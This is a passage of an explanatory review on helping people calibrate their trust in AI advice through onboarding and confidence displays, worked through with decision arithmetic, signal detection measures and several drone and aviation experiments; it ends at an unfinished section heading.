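# Teaching users when to trust an AI: tutorials, early tasks and confidence displays, with drone piloting as a case

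## Calibrated trust and the decision to intervene

People who supervise an AI system have to decide when to let it work and when to do the job themselves. At every inspection point, the operator of a drone that surveys roads for potholes must either accept the result of the drone's automatic image check or judge the photograph by eye. The automatic check is faster and, in clear weather, usually right. It is much less accurate in fog or a thunderstorm, and an operator who keeps using it in those conditions will file many wrong reports. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, built an online simulator around this choice. Because the choice has two options and a few known success rates, it is a convenient case for working out what good supervision would be.

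Designers have two main ways to help such an operator. One is onboarding, which covers everything that prepares a user for an AI system before unsupervised use, such as tutorials and practice. Practice can include controlled early tasks, for which the designer chooses the difficulty, the AI's errors and the feedback so that the user learns from them at low risk. The other is a confidence display, an interface element that shows the AI's estimate of how likely it is to be right, in general or case by case. This differs from transparency, which is information on how the AI reached its advice. Either method could make operators feel better about the drone without improving their choices at inspection points, so evaluators have to measure users' behavior separately from their stated opinions of the system.

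### Trust and reliance

Much of the later work on AI uses terms from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). The paper defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is behaviour, such as pressing the "Auto" button or leaving an autopilot engaged. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by logging choices.

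Trust influences whether people rely on automation but doesn't determine it. Lee and See borrow a psychological framework in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts the automation may still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option. Someone who generally trusts an adviser can also reject a particular recommendation.

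Calibrating users' trust in a system may not change whether they follow its advice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system. The information helped calibrate users' confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, so a questionnaire about confidence alone would have made the information seem more useful than it was.

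Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. Appropriate reliance is accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust in the literature, and they note that researchers often confuse it with appropriate reliance, although trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. In the pothole survey, over-reliance can lead the operator to miss a real hole because the automatic check reported nothing (an omission error), or to pass on the check's report of a hole that does not exist (a commission error).

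Lee and See's cases show why more trust is not always better. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted an automated navigation system and failed to intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Raising trust equally in both places would have helped the mills but made another grounding more likely. Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, still warn that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

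### How trust forms and how it can miss

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. Trust can be correct on average and still be useless for deciding when to intervene. Suppose the automatic check is right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad, but the operator's estimate of its accuracy falls only from 72% to 68% when the weather turns bad. If good and bad weather are equally common, the operator's average estimate is 70%, which is exactly correct. Lee and See use the term poor resolution for cases like this, where a large change in capability produces a small change in trust.

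Lee and See add a further property, specificity. Trust has high temporal specificity if it follows the automation's capability from moment to moment, and high functional specificity if it attaches to a particular function or mode instead of the whole system. An operator might learn to trust the drone's navigation fully but its image check only in daylight. Training can apparently help operators match their trust to the automation's capability in this way. Lee and See cite work by Masalonis in which training made trust more appropriate for air traffic control aids whose reliability depended on the situation.

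Trust also takes time to adjust. In experiments reviewed by Lee and See, Lee and Moray found that a fault lowers trust most immediately, that its remaining effect decays exponentially, and that trust takes time to recover. Their time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance. This delay is harmless while conditions are stable, but when a storm arrives between two inspection points, an operator whose trust is still based on the sunny weather will keep pressing "Auto" for a while.

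A user's trust at the first inspection point depends on what came before it. Hoff and Bashir, whose model Okamura and Yamada summarise, distinguish dispositional trust (a person's general tendency to trust), situational trust (which depends on the setting and the person's state) and learned trust (which comes from knowledge of the system). They divide learned trust into initial learned trust, which exists before the person interacts with the system, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during the interaction. A briefing affects initial learned trust, while a live confidence display mostly affects dynamic learned trust. Practice sessions affect both, since a trainee who flies the simulated drone is already using it.

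Initial trust can matter because experience may not quickly correct a bad first impression. Lee and See explain that trust and reliance form a closed loop: people who distrust a system do not use it, so they see little of what it can do. For example, two operators may both think they judge photographs correctly 75% of the time, but one expects the automatic check to be right 70% of the time and the other expects 80%. In good weather, the second operator presses "Auto" and can discover that the check does better than expected, while the first inspects everything by hand and learns nothing about the check. A ten-point difference in initial expectations can thus become a permanent difference in behaviour, which may partly explain why studies find that some people use automation almost always and others almost never.

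The loop is strongest for automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, because operators can see how it performs only by handing control to it. When a system only highlights possible targets, operators can still see its output even if they ignore it. Over-reliance can also persist, because an operator who presses "Auto" in a storm sees plenty of automatic results but needs ground-truth feedback to know that they are wrong. This feedback tells the operator the correct answer after a decision, and a drone survey often cannot provide it immediately.

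### The decision rule

If trust and self-confidence are both expressed as probabilities, the operator can compare *p*(AI), the chance that the automatic result is right at this inspection point, with *p*(person), the chance that the operator's own judgement would be right. If all mistakes are equally serious and neither option takes more effort, the operator should rely on the AI when *p*(AI) is greater than *p*(person) and intervene when it is smaller.

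In the simulator, the automatic check is right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad. The operator is right 75% of the time in both, the figure Okamura and Yamada gave their participants. If half the inspection points are in each kind of weather, an operator who always relies on the check is right (90 + 50) / 2 = 70% of the time, and one who always inspects by hand is right 75% of the time. An operator who relies on the check in good weather and inspects by hand in bad weather is right (90 + 75) / 2 = 82.5% of the time.

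The operator in the earlier example never uses the check, because their estimate of it moves only between 68% and 72% and never rises above 75%. Their trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but they lose all 7.5 points that switching could have added.

The same arithmetic shows that a general increase in trust can either lower or raise accuracy. Suppose a tutorial persuades an operator to press "Auto" at 80% of inspection points instead of 50%, regardless of the weather. Accuracy falls from 72.5% to 71%, though a trust questionnaire would very likely show an improvement. If bad weather affects only one point in ten, the automatic check is right 86% of the time overall, and the same tutorial raises accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%. The operator has not learned to tell good conditions from bad in either case. The outcome depends on how often the AI fails in the test, which is a reason to be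 careful with experiments that report only a gain in accuracy.

Okamura and Yamada use this comparison to define over-trust as believing that the AI is better at the task when the user is better, and under-trust as the opposite mistake. Their method displays a warning, called a trust calibration cue, only when the user's choices suggest one of these errors. This definition is narrower than Lee and See's because it counts only errors that put the user's estimate of the AI on the wrong side of the user's own success rate. An operator who believes that the bad-weather check is right 65% of the time overestimates it by 15 points but still takes over, because the operator's own success rate is 75%.

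The operator also has to estimate that success rate, and people are not very good at it. Lee and See report an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another study, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among people in a familiar city, whose self-confidence was high, than among people in an unfamiliar one. An operator may know exactly how reliable the drone is, but if he believes his own inspections are right 95% of the time, he will inspect everything manually and be right only 75% of the time. Onboarding that teaches only about the AI therefore leaves out the operator's own accuracy, which he also needs to know to decide when to intervene.

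Real operators also care about things other than accuracy. Manual inspection takes longer, and they may have other work to do. Okamura and Yamada suggest that multiplying *p*(person) by a factor γ could account for this, with γ below 1 for someone who would rather not do the task by hand. At γ = 0.6, a manual success rate of 75% counts as 45%, and it becomes sensible to hand even the bad-weather checks to the drone. An experimenter who scored accuracy alone would record that as over-reliance. Missing a pothole may also be much worse than falsely reporting one, in which case a rule based on the chance of being right needs to account for how serious each kind of mistake is.

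### When confidence information is worth having

An operator can see the weather, but in many tasks nothing so obvious marks the cases that the AI will get wrong. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which people may be able to recognise, from random ones, which follow no pattern. If all errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is to find out whether the person or the AI is better on average and always use that one. Judging case by case helps only if something distinguishes the cases the AI will get wrong, and a confidence display is meant to do this.

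Whether overriding an AI on its low-confidence cases improves accuracy depends on the person as much as on the display. If an AI is right on 90% of its high-confidence cases and 60% of its low-confidence cases, with equal numbers of each, always following it gives 75% accuracy. A person who is also right 75% of the time, on both kinds of case, and overrides the AI only on the low-confidence ones gets (90 + 75) / 2 = 82.5%. A person who is right 55% of the time and does the same gets (90 + 55) / 2 = 72.5%, which is worse than always following the AI. A low confidence score means that the AI is less reliable than usual, but the user may still be less reliable than the AI.

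In this example the display helps only people whose own accuracy is between 60% and 90%. People below 60% should always follow the AI, and people above 90% should always ignore it. The benefit is largest for people who are right 75% of the time, about as often as the AI is on average, and shrinks on either side. Someone who is right 85% of the time working alone would reach 87.5% with the display. Two experiments with the same display could therefore reach opposite conclusions, both correct, if their participants differed in accuracy.

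All this assumes that the person's accuracy does not vary with the AI's confidence, but it often will, because some cases, such as blurred photographs, are hard for everyone. Suppose the person who averages 75% is right on 88% of the AI's high-confidence cases and only 62% of its low-confidence ones. Overriding the low-confidence cases now gives 76%, which removes nearly all the gain. If the person's two figures are 90% and 60%, the same as the AI's, there is no gain at all. A person with 85% and 55% averages 70%, which is above the AI's 60% on its low-confidence cases, but overriding those cases lowers the joint result to 72.5% because the person is less accurate than the AI on those particular cases.

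The opposite pattern is favourable. A person who is right on 65% of the AI's high-confidence cases and 85% of its low-confidence ones also averages 75%, but together the two reach 87.5%. Okamura and Yamada assumed this sort of difference in their bad-weather condition, expecting fog to hurt the drone's image check more than it hurt the operator. They based this on earlier studies in which people recognised objects in blurred and noisy images better than the best neural networks of the time. That assumption would need a fresh test with newer image models. In any application, users need to know how well they do on the cases where the AI's confidence is low, and a tutorial that gives only overall success rates leaves this out.

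### Measuring reliance

Researchers use two rates to judge whether training has improved decisions. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. A person who accepts all advice has a hit rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of zero, so either rate alone is easy to misread.

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, turns the pair into two other quantities. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong. Response bias, written c, measures how far the person leans towards accepting or rejecting regardless of which it is. Both use a function z, which converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes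 about −1. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts (one minus the correct rejection rate), then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)  and  c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

A d′ of zero means the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong, and a negative c means the operator leans towards accepting advice. The following table gives invented counts for one operator before training and after each of two courses, with 100 pieces of right advice and 100 of wrong advice each time.

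| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions (of 200) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69 | 69 | 138 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| After a course that only raises acceptance | 84 | 50 | 134 | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| After a course that improves discrimination | 84 | 84 | 168 | 1.99 | 0.00 |

Both courses raise the hit rate from 69% to 84%. The first leads the operator to accept more often in all cases, leaving d′ unchanged, while the second teaches the operator to tell the cases apart.

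A bias towards accepting advice can improve accuracy when the AI is usually right. Half of the advice in the table is wrong. If 90% were right instead, in a yes-or-no task where rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, the first course would improve accuracy from 69% to about 81%. The operator from the second course would get 84%, but accepting everything would get 90%. Despite good discrimination, this operator rejects advice too often for an AI this reliable. The bias that maximises accuracy is c = ln(*share wrong* / *share right*) / d′. For the second course this is about −1.1, which would raise the operator's accuracy to about 93%. An evaluation therefore needs to measure discrimination and bias, as well as how often the AI was right.

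What d′ refers to can also differ between studies. Okamura and Yamada calculate it for finding potholes, so the "signal" is a hole in the road, not a correct piece of advice. Their automatic check has a d′ of 1.8 in good weather and 0.1 in bad weather, when it can barely tell a damaged road from a sound one.

Schemmer and colleagues raise a more awkward problem with hit rates, which is that people can agree with the AI without relying on it. An operator who never looks at the advice but is right 75% of the time by eye, with mistakes independent of the AI's, will appear to accept 75% of the right advice and reject 75% of the wrong advice, for a respectable d′ of 1.35. Their remedy is to record an answer before and after the advice appears, and to count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. They then calculate how often people switch to correct advice, and how often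 people keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

The remedy makes people do every task themselves first, which is the work a supervisor would like to hand over. It also does not fit the drone operator, who chooses between "Auto" and "Manual" before seeing any result. In that case, a researcher can count how often the operator chose the option that was more likely to be right.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

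The gains from a confidence display depend on the accuracy of its numbers. An AI's confidence is calibrated if, among all the cases for which it shows 80%, it is right on 80%. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 90% of one group of cases and 60% of the other, and the person is right 75% of the time. If the display shows 80% for the weaker group, the person accepts the advice because the figure is above 75%, and the joint result drops from 82.5% to 75%. If it correctly shows 60% for the weaker group but shows 70% for the stronger one, the person overrides the AI on every case and again gets 75%. Either error eliminates the display's entire benefit. A calibrated display can still be uninformative. If it showed 75% for every case, it would be accurate on average but give the person no reason to treat any case differently.

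Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how an AI's miscalibrated confidence affects people. Their 126 participants chose which of three cities a photograph showed, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 people, but its average displayed confidence was 60% in the first group, 70% in the second and 80% in the third.

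Accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points with the calibrated display, but by only 7.2 points with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one. People took more wrong advice with the overconfident display, with a misuse rate of 41.3%, against 28.2% with the calibrated display. With the underconfident display, they adopted the AI's advice 40.5% of the time, against 57.0% with the calibrated display. Only 26.2% of those with the overconfident display recognised it as overconfident, and only 28.6% of those with the underconfident display recognised it as underconfident. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly among the groups, even though the displays had changed how people used the advice.

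In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave another 126 people what they call trust calibration support. They told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, gave feedback after each practice task, and reported the AI's overall performance at the end of practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated display now recognised the problem. With the overconfident display, the misuse rate fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. But adoption of the advice also fell, from 69.6% to 46.1%, as people rejected correct suggestions along with wrong ones, and people working with the AI performed no better overall. Because the comparison is between two separate experiments, participants were not randomly assigned to receive support or go without it, and the effects of the three parts of the support cannot be separated. Still, the drop in adoption fits Lee and See's idea of specificity.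 Participants had learned that the confidence figures were off, and they also lowered their trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before.

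## Drone experiments that show the AI's confidence

Everyone in Li and colleagues' photograph experiment saw a confidence percentage. The results therefore show that an accurate display is better than a misleading one, but not whether it is better than no display. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, compared people with and without confidence labels in a simulated control station for uninhabited vehicles, a category that includes aerial drones. The labels were accurate, and the participants who saw them understood them and changed their behaviour in response, but they did no better overall than those without labels.

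### Two hundred missions with a fallible adviser

Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 undergraduates each complete 200 short missions. In each mission, participants chose the better of two vehicles for reaching a search area. The vehicles could travel by air, land or water, and participants compared them on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect them. Environmental factors, such as rain, could make a vehicle better or worse than its basic figures. These factors and the weight of each criterion changed from mission to mission.

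An automated adviser, the Recommender, proposed one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. Participants had 25 seconds to choose, and then learned whether they and the Recommender had been right. The Recommender was right on 75% of missions. On the rest, it had overlooked a relevant environmental factor, miscalculated the effect of one, or done both.

Sixty-seven participants saw a label with each recommendation, describing the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The other 64 saw no labels. Those who saw the labels learned in training that they meant 90% and 60%, which matched the Recommender's actual accuracy. In each block of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 recommendations with the higher label were right, as were 30 of the 50 with the lower label.

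The researchers also varied transparency. Each participant completed one block with a basic display, which showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each criterion, and one with a full display, which charted its scores for both vehicles and the factors behind them. With the full display, a careful participant could spot errors such as a missing rain symbol or a wrong sum. The researchers put harmless errors of this kind into 10% of the missions with correct advice to keep participants from rejecting advice as soon as they noticed an error.

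The table gives the average results. The last column combines the two rates for a block of 75 right and 25 wrong recommendations.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c | Missions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, basic display | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 | 81.8% |
| Labels, basic display | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 | 83.3% |
| No labels, full display | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 | 86.5% |
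| Labels, full display | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 | 86.5% |

The labels had no significant overall effect on any of these measures. They also did not change decision time (about 11 seconds with or without them), workload, trust or usability ratings.

### A shift in bias without a gain in sensitivity

Participants had not ignored the labels. Within the group that saw them, behaviour differed clearly between the two kinds of mission:

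| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c | Missions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat", basic display | 85% | 74% | 1.76 | −0.17 | 80.6% |
| "Highly", basic display | 89% | 62% | 1.60 | −0.48 | 86.3% |
| "Somewhat", full display | 89% | 75% | 1.99 | −0.29 | 83.4% |
| "Highly", full display | 93% | 67% | 2.01 | −0.57 | 90.4% |

When the Recommender was labeled only somewhat confident, people rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong. They also took longer to make a correct decision (12.0 seconds against 10.3) and rated their workload slightly higher. The difference in c between the two labels was large, but the difference in d′ was not significant.

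A participant may study the mission, form an impression of how good Plan A looks, and accept the plan if that impression is strong enough. The label changes how strong the impression has to be. After "somewhat confident", the participant needs a stronger impression and so accepts fewer recommendations, both correct and incorrect. The label doesn't make the impression more accurate, so d′ stays about the same.

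There was little reason for it to become sharper, because Tatasciore and colleagues assigned the labels at random among the right recommendations and, separately, among the wrong ones. The "somewhat" missions were therefore no harder for a person to judge than the others, and the label didn't indicate where in the calculation an error might be.

Moving the threshold can still improve accuracy. By the formula given earlier, the best c for "somewhat" missions with the basic display is about −0.23, and participants came close, averaging −0.17. For "highly" missions the best value is about −1.4, but they averaged only −0.48, so they were far too sceptical of the Recommender's best advice. Accepting all of it without checking would have given them 90% accuracy on those missions instead of 86.3%.

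Even perfect use of the labels would have added less than two percentage points to accuracy. A participant with a d′ of 1.8 who always sets the threshold at the best level gets 85.4% of missions right without labels, and 87.2% with labels and a separate threshold for each. An experiment with about 65 people in each group could easily miss an improvement of that size. The labelled group was 1.5 points ahead with the basic display, mostly because it accepted slightly more correct advice, but there was no difference with the full display.

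Participants' skill without help explains much of this. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, they chose the right vehicle 82% to 84% of the time and took about 14 seconds per mission. With the Recommender's advice and the basic display but no labels, they were faster but no more accurate. Someone who is right 83% of the time should follow the "highly confident" advice and work out the other missions alone, which gives an expected accuracy of 86.5% by the arithmetic of the earlier value-of-confidence example. Participants with the basic display scored about three points lower than that, mainly because they kept overruling good advice labeled "highly confident".

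### What the full display added

Showing the Recommender's reasoning helped participants, which the labels had not done. Among people without labels, the hit rate rose from 85% to 91% and d′ from 1.79 to 2.18. They also made correct decisions about a second faster, and their workload fell slightly. Trust rose from 2.29 to 2.58 on a five-point scale.

The correct rejection rate was 72% with the basic display and 73% with the full one, so the improvement in d′ came almost entirely from people accepting more correct advice, which also pushed c further towards agreement. With the full display, people still accepted more than a quarter of the Recommender's wrong recommendations, even though the evidence of each mistake was on the screen. An organisation mainly worried about people accepting bad recommendations would therefore have gained little from the full display, although trust, speed and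 d′ all improved.

Tatasciore and colleagues had expected the labels and the full display to complement each other, so that a low-confidence label would prompt people to check the reasoning and the full display would give them something to check. They found no sign of this. On "somewhat" missions, participants rejected 75% of wrong advice with the full display and 74% with the basic one.

An earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of trials how reliable the automation was. In that experiment, unlike the later one, participants in the low-reliability blocks were better at rejecting wrong advice when the display showed more of the automation's reasoning. Perhaps a warning about a whole block gets people into the habit of checking the advice, while a label that changes from one mission to the next only makes them more hesitant, though neither experiment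 tested this directly.

### Why confidence helped pilots facing ice

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had a much better result with a confidence display. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator, with a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots who saw the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and more often reversed an initial response that was not working.

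Tatasciore and colleagues think the results differed because low confidence meant different things in the two studies. In the icing study, high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25%. Some pilots reported disagreeing with the aid whenever its confidence was low. In the vehicle study, "somewhat confident" advice was still right 60% of the time.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose there are only two options, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, and the AI shows high and low confidence equally often. With the icing figures, someone who accepts all the advice is right (89 + 25) / 2 = 57% of the time. Someone who rejects the low-confidence advice is right (89 + 75) / 2 = 82% of the time, a gain of 25 points. With the vehicle figures, accepting all the advice gives 75% accuracy, but rejecting all the "somewhat confident" advice lowers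 this to (90 + 40) / 2 = 65%. Rejecting low-confidence advice without checking it helps only if that advice is wrong more than half the time.

This makes the icing result harder to generalise. When there are only two options, an aid that is wrong three times out of four would be right more often if it recommended the opposite, and a well-calibrated aid should never recommend an option it rates below 50%. If the icing decision had only two options, part of the display's benefit came from letting pilots correct a fault in the advice. With more than two options, the aid's best guess can be sensible even if it is usually wrong, but pilots who reject it still don't know which of the other options is right.

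The explanation also does not account for the students' reluctance to accept high-confidence advice, which was right 90% of the time, because such advice was about equally good in both studies. It does little to explain why the pilots were more willing to reverse a response. An icing encounter unfolds over time, so a pilot can try something, watch the aircraft and try something else, whereas each of the students' missions ended with a single choice. The participants and the display format also differed. Isolating the effect of the 25% figure would require running one task with one kind of participant and changing only how often the low-confidence advice is right.

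Tatasciore and colleagues also suggest that concurrent workload may explain a different set of positive results. In experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey, people who were doing another task at the same time did better with graded alarms, which could read "ok", "potentially too high" or "too high", than with two-state alarms. The students in the vehicle study had no other task and usually finished well within the 25-second limit, so they could check every recommendation and had less need of a label.

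Based on the vehicle study's figures, confidence labels could help more when an operator lacks time to check every mission. An operator who is right 83% of the time when working alone, but can check only half of the missions, would average (83 + 75) / 2 = 79% by checking a random half and accepting the advice on the rest. Checking only the "somewhat confident" half would raise that to (83 + 90) / 2 = 86.5%. This gain of 7.5 percentage points is about four times what the labels could offer a participant with time to check everything. The icing pilots also had to fly an aircraft while considering the aid's advice, so the same reasoning may apply to them, although Tatasciore and colleagues do not make that argument.

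The wording of the labels seems less likely to be the cause. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that gave its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage. None of these formats improved their use of the aid.

### A robot's estimate of its own chances

People in the vehicle study could check a finished recommendation, but a drone operator choosing between "Auto" and "Manual" has to decide before there is any result to check. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested a confidence display for that kind of decision, using a simulated ground robot. Its 155 online participants had to get the robot across a grid to a goal. They could drive it themselves, let it drive, switch between the two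 at any time, or abort the mission. Driving into a crater failed the mission, and debris threw the robot off course if it was driving itself.

Before some missions, the screen showed the robot's confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The software calculated this rating by simulating 100 attempts at the mission. Each attempt lost one point per move, gained 100 for reaching the goal and lost 100 for hitting a crater. The software then compared the weight of the scores above zero with the weight of those below. If the two were about equal, the label was "fair".

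Conlon and colleagues gave some participants these informed reports and others randomly chosen reports, and everyone also did missions with no report. Missions failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. Some of the reduction may have come from people giving up, because they also aborted more missions when they saw a report. Aborting could have been sensible, because participants started each mission with five bonus points and lost all five if it failed but only three if they aborted. They were therefore better off aborting than letting a robot drive itself if its chance of success was below 40%. The statistical test covered 904 missions and apparently treated them as independent, though many came from the same people, so the evidence is probably weaker than the reported *p* < 0.0001 suggests.

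Informed reports hardly changed people's stated trust in the robot. Ratings of its capability and reliability were slightly higher with informed reports than with none, but neither difference was significant. The ratings did rise sharply when the robot drove well.

To measure behaviour, Conlon and colleagues counted the robot's moves (*R*) and the participant's moves (*P*) and calculated

control proportion = (*R* − *P*) / (*R* + *P*).

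The result is 1 if the robot does all the driving and −1 if the person does. A mission with 30 robot moves and 10 manual ones scores 0.5. Participants drove more themselves after a report of "bad" or "very bad" than after one of "good" or "very good", as a designer would want. But they tended to follow the reports regardless of accuracy, including the random ones. A confidence display can therefore change how much people rely on the robot from mission to mission, even when those changes are unrelated to what the robot can do. Li and colleagues' participants had similar trouble recognising a misleading display.

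### Pilots who share the controls

Some drone assistants use shared control, in which software adjusts the pilot's commands during the flight, so the pilot has no separate recommendation to accept or reject. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022) built such a system for landing a real drone on one of several small platforms, which the pilot viewed from a distance that made depth hard to judge. The software had to infer the intended platform from the pilot's joystick commands and images from two downward-facing cameras. It calculated its own target velocity, and the drone flew at the average of that and the pilot's.

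Each of the 28 participants made ten landings with the assistant and ten without it. They succeeded in 98.2% of landings with it and 51.4% without it, and prior experience no longer predicted success when the assistant was on. The assistant displayed neither its confidence nor its intentions. Its corrections were small while the drone was far from any platform, because the pilot's goal was unclear, and grew as the drone approached one. Pilots could sense this change only from how the drone handled, and some did not notice the assistant at all.

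Backman and colleagues measured landing accuracy, time, distance and workload. Their final survey included one statement about trust, and 85% of participants agreed that they trusted the assistant's actions. About a fifth complained that they could not tell what it was doing, and a similar number wanted a light, a sound or some other cue.

Participants also became less careful as they got used to the assistant. They flew faster and descended more aggressively in the later assisted landings, and some called themselves reckless. The average landing error grew from 8 to 11 centimetres, and four of the five failures came in the last four assisted landings. Without the assistant, participants improved with practice. It is hard to call this over-reliance when the assistant nearly always saved the landing, and participants may have been testing its limits because a crash had no consequences for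 them. But the success rate for pilot and software together does not measure whether pilots would have noticed the assistant steering them wrong.

The same researchers responded to the complaints in a later system, described in *From Novice to Skilled* (Backman, Kulić and Chung, 2023). The 29 participants flew missions that combined landings with inspections, which required photographing a platform from above. Everyone flew with the assistant alone, with the assistant plus red and green lights on the drone, and with the assistant plus a headset that drew the drone's height and heading over the pilot's view. The researchers did not explain the lights, so participants had to work out what they meant.

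The software had learned when to switch on the lights by practising with simulated pilots. Some of these eased off the controls when they saw red, and took the photograph or started to descend when they saw green. Green therefore meant something like "ready, go ahead". The lights did not show how confident the software was that an attempt would succeed.

Participants succeeded on about 96% of tasks with or without the lights. With the lights, inspections took about 19% less time and the drone covered about 18% less distance, but landings were no faster. Pilots reported less mental demand and a better understanding of what the assistant was prompting them to do, and on average they ranked the version with lights first of the three. The surveys covered teamwork and confidence in completing the task, but not trust.

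The lights also changed what pilots did when no light was on. One mission began close to the target with the drone already lined up, so the software had little movement to infer the pilot's goal from and switched on the green light late. Some participants hovered above the platform waiting for the light, although they would otherwise have tried to land from that position. They apparently treated green as permission to land. Because the assistant worked well almost every time, Backman and colleagues could not observe how pilots would respond to a wrong green light.

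The assistant worked less well in an outdoor trial, where the drone had to estimate its position without the laboratory's motion-capture cameras. The first author succeeded on 80% of assisted landings and 85% of assisted inspections. A pilot moving from the laboratory to the field would need to know about that drop. A calibrated confidence display could show it, but the outdoor flights did not test the lights.

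### What a single confidence figure can hide

Two drone experiments from 2026 are relevant to the design of confidence displays, although neither showed users an AI's confidence. In *Cognitive Mechanisms in Drone Delivery Interaction Interfaces*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of pop-up window for delivery instructions in a simulated control station, one that appeared when triggered and one that stayed on the screen. They also varied training, with half of the participants watching a three-minute video and taking a five-minute tutorial before they flew. Neither the type of pop-up nor the training had a significant effect on completion time or workload. With 32 usable participants in four groups, the experiment was likely to detect only a large effect.

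Eye tracking suggested that people looked at the important information sooner with the triggered pop-up, but Zhang and colleagues give no significance test for the difference. They also contradict themselves about which pop-up produced the longer eye movements. The experiment did not measure whether operators relied on automation correctly, so faster attention to a pop-up is not evidence of better decisions about when to intervene.

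Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, measured such decisions. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones using a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss conflicts or to raise false alarms. Researchers who study alarms divide the user's response into compliance, or acting on an alert, and reliance in a narrow sense, or not intervening while the aid is silent. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) had already examined the two separately in experiments with a simulated drone. Jackson and colleagues made misses and false alarms equally noticeable, so that neither would affect people more simply because it stood out more.

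Trust fell by a similar amount with both kinds of unreliable aid, but people complied with alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses and relied more on the absence of an alert when it was prone to false alarms.

An invented example shows why their behaviour makes sense. Suppose 50 of 100 encounters are real conflicts. A miss-prone aid raises an alert for 30 of them and never raises a false alarm, so its alerts are always right, but its silence is right only 50 times out of 70, or 71%. A false-alarm-prone aid raises an alert for all 50 conflicts and for 20 safe encounters, so its silence is always right, but its alerts are right only 71% of the time. Both aids are correct in 80% of encounters, and a display that showed "80%" would be accurate for either. But an operator using the miss-prone aid should act on every alert and keep watching when there is none, while an operator using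 the false-alarm-prone aid should question the alerts and can relax between them. To support those decisions, the display would need separate figures for alerts and silence.

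## Drone experiments with warnings triggered by over-reliance

Even with an accurate, well-placed reliability display, operators still have to notice a change and act on it. Okamura and Yamada suspected that people with a settled habit might do neither. The loop between trust and reliance helps sustain such a habit, since an operator who always presses "Auto" never learns how well they could judge the photographs by eye in a storm.

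In the pothole simulator, people who pressed "Auto" saw the automatic result next to the photograph for three seconds, so they had some chance of spotting a mistake. People who pressed "Manual" never saw what the automatic check would have reported. Okamura and Yamada designed their trust calibration cue as an external prompt to interrupt the habit of pressing either button.

### How the software detects over-reliance

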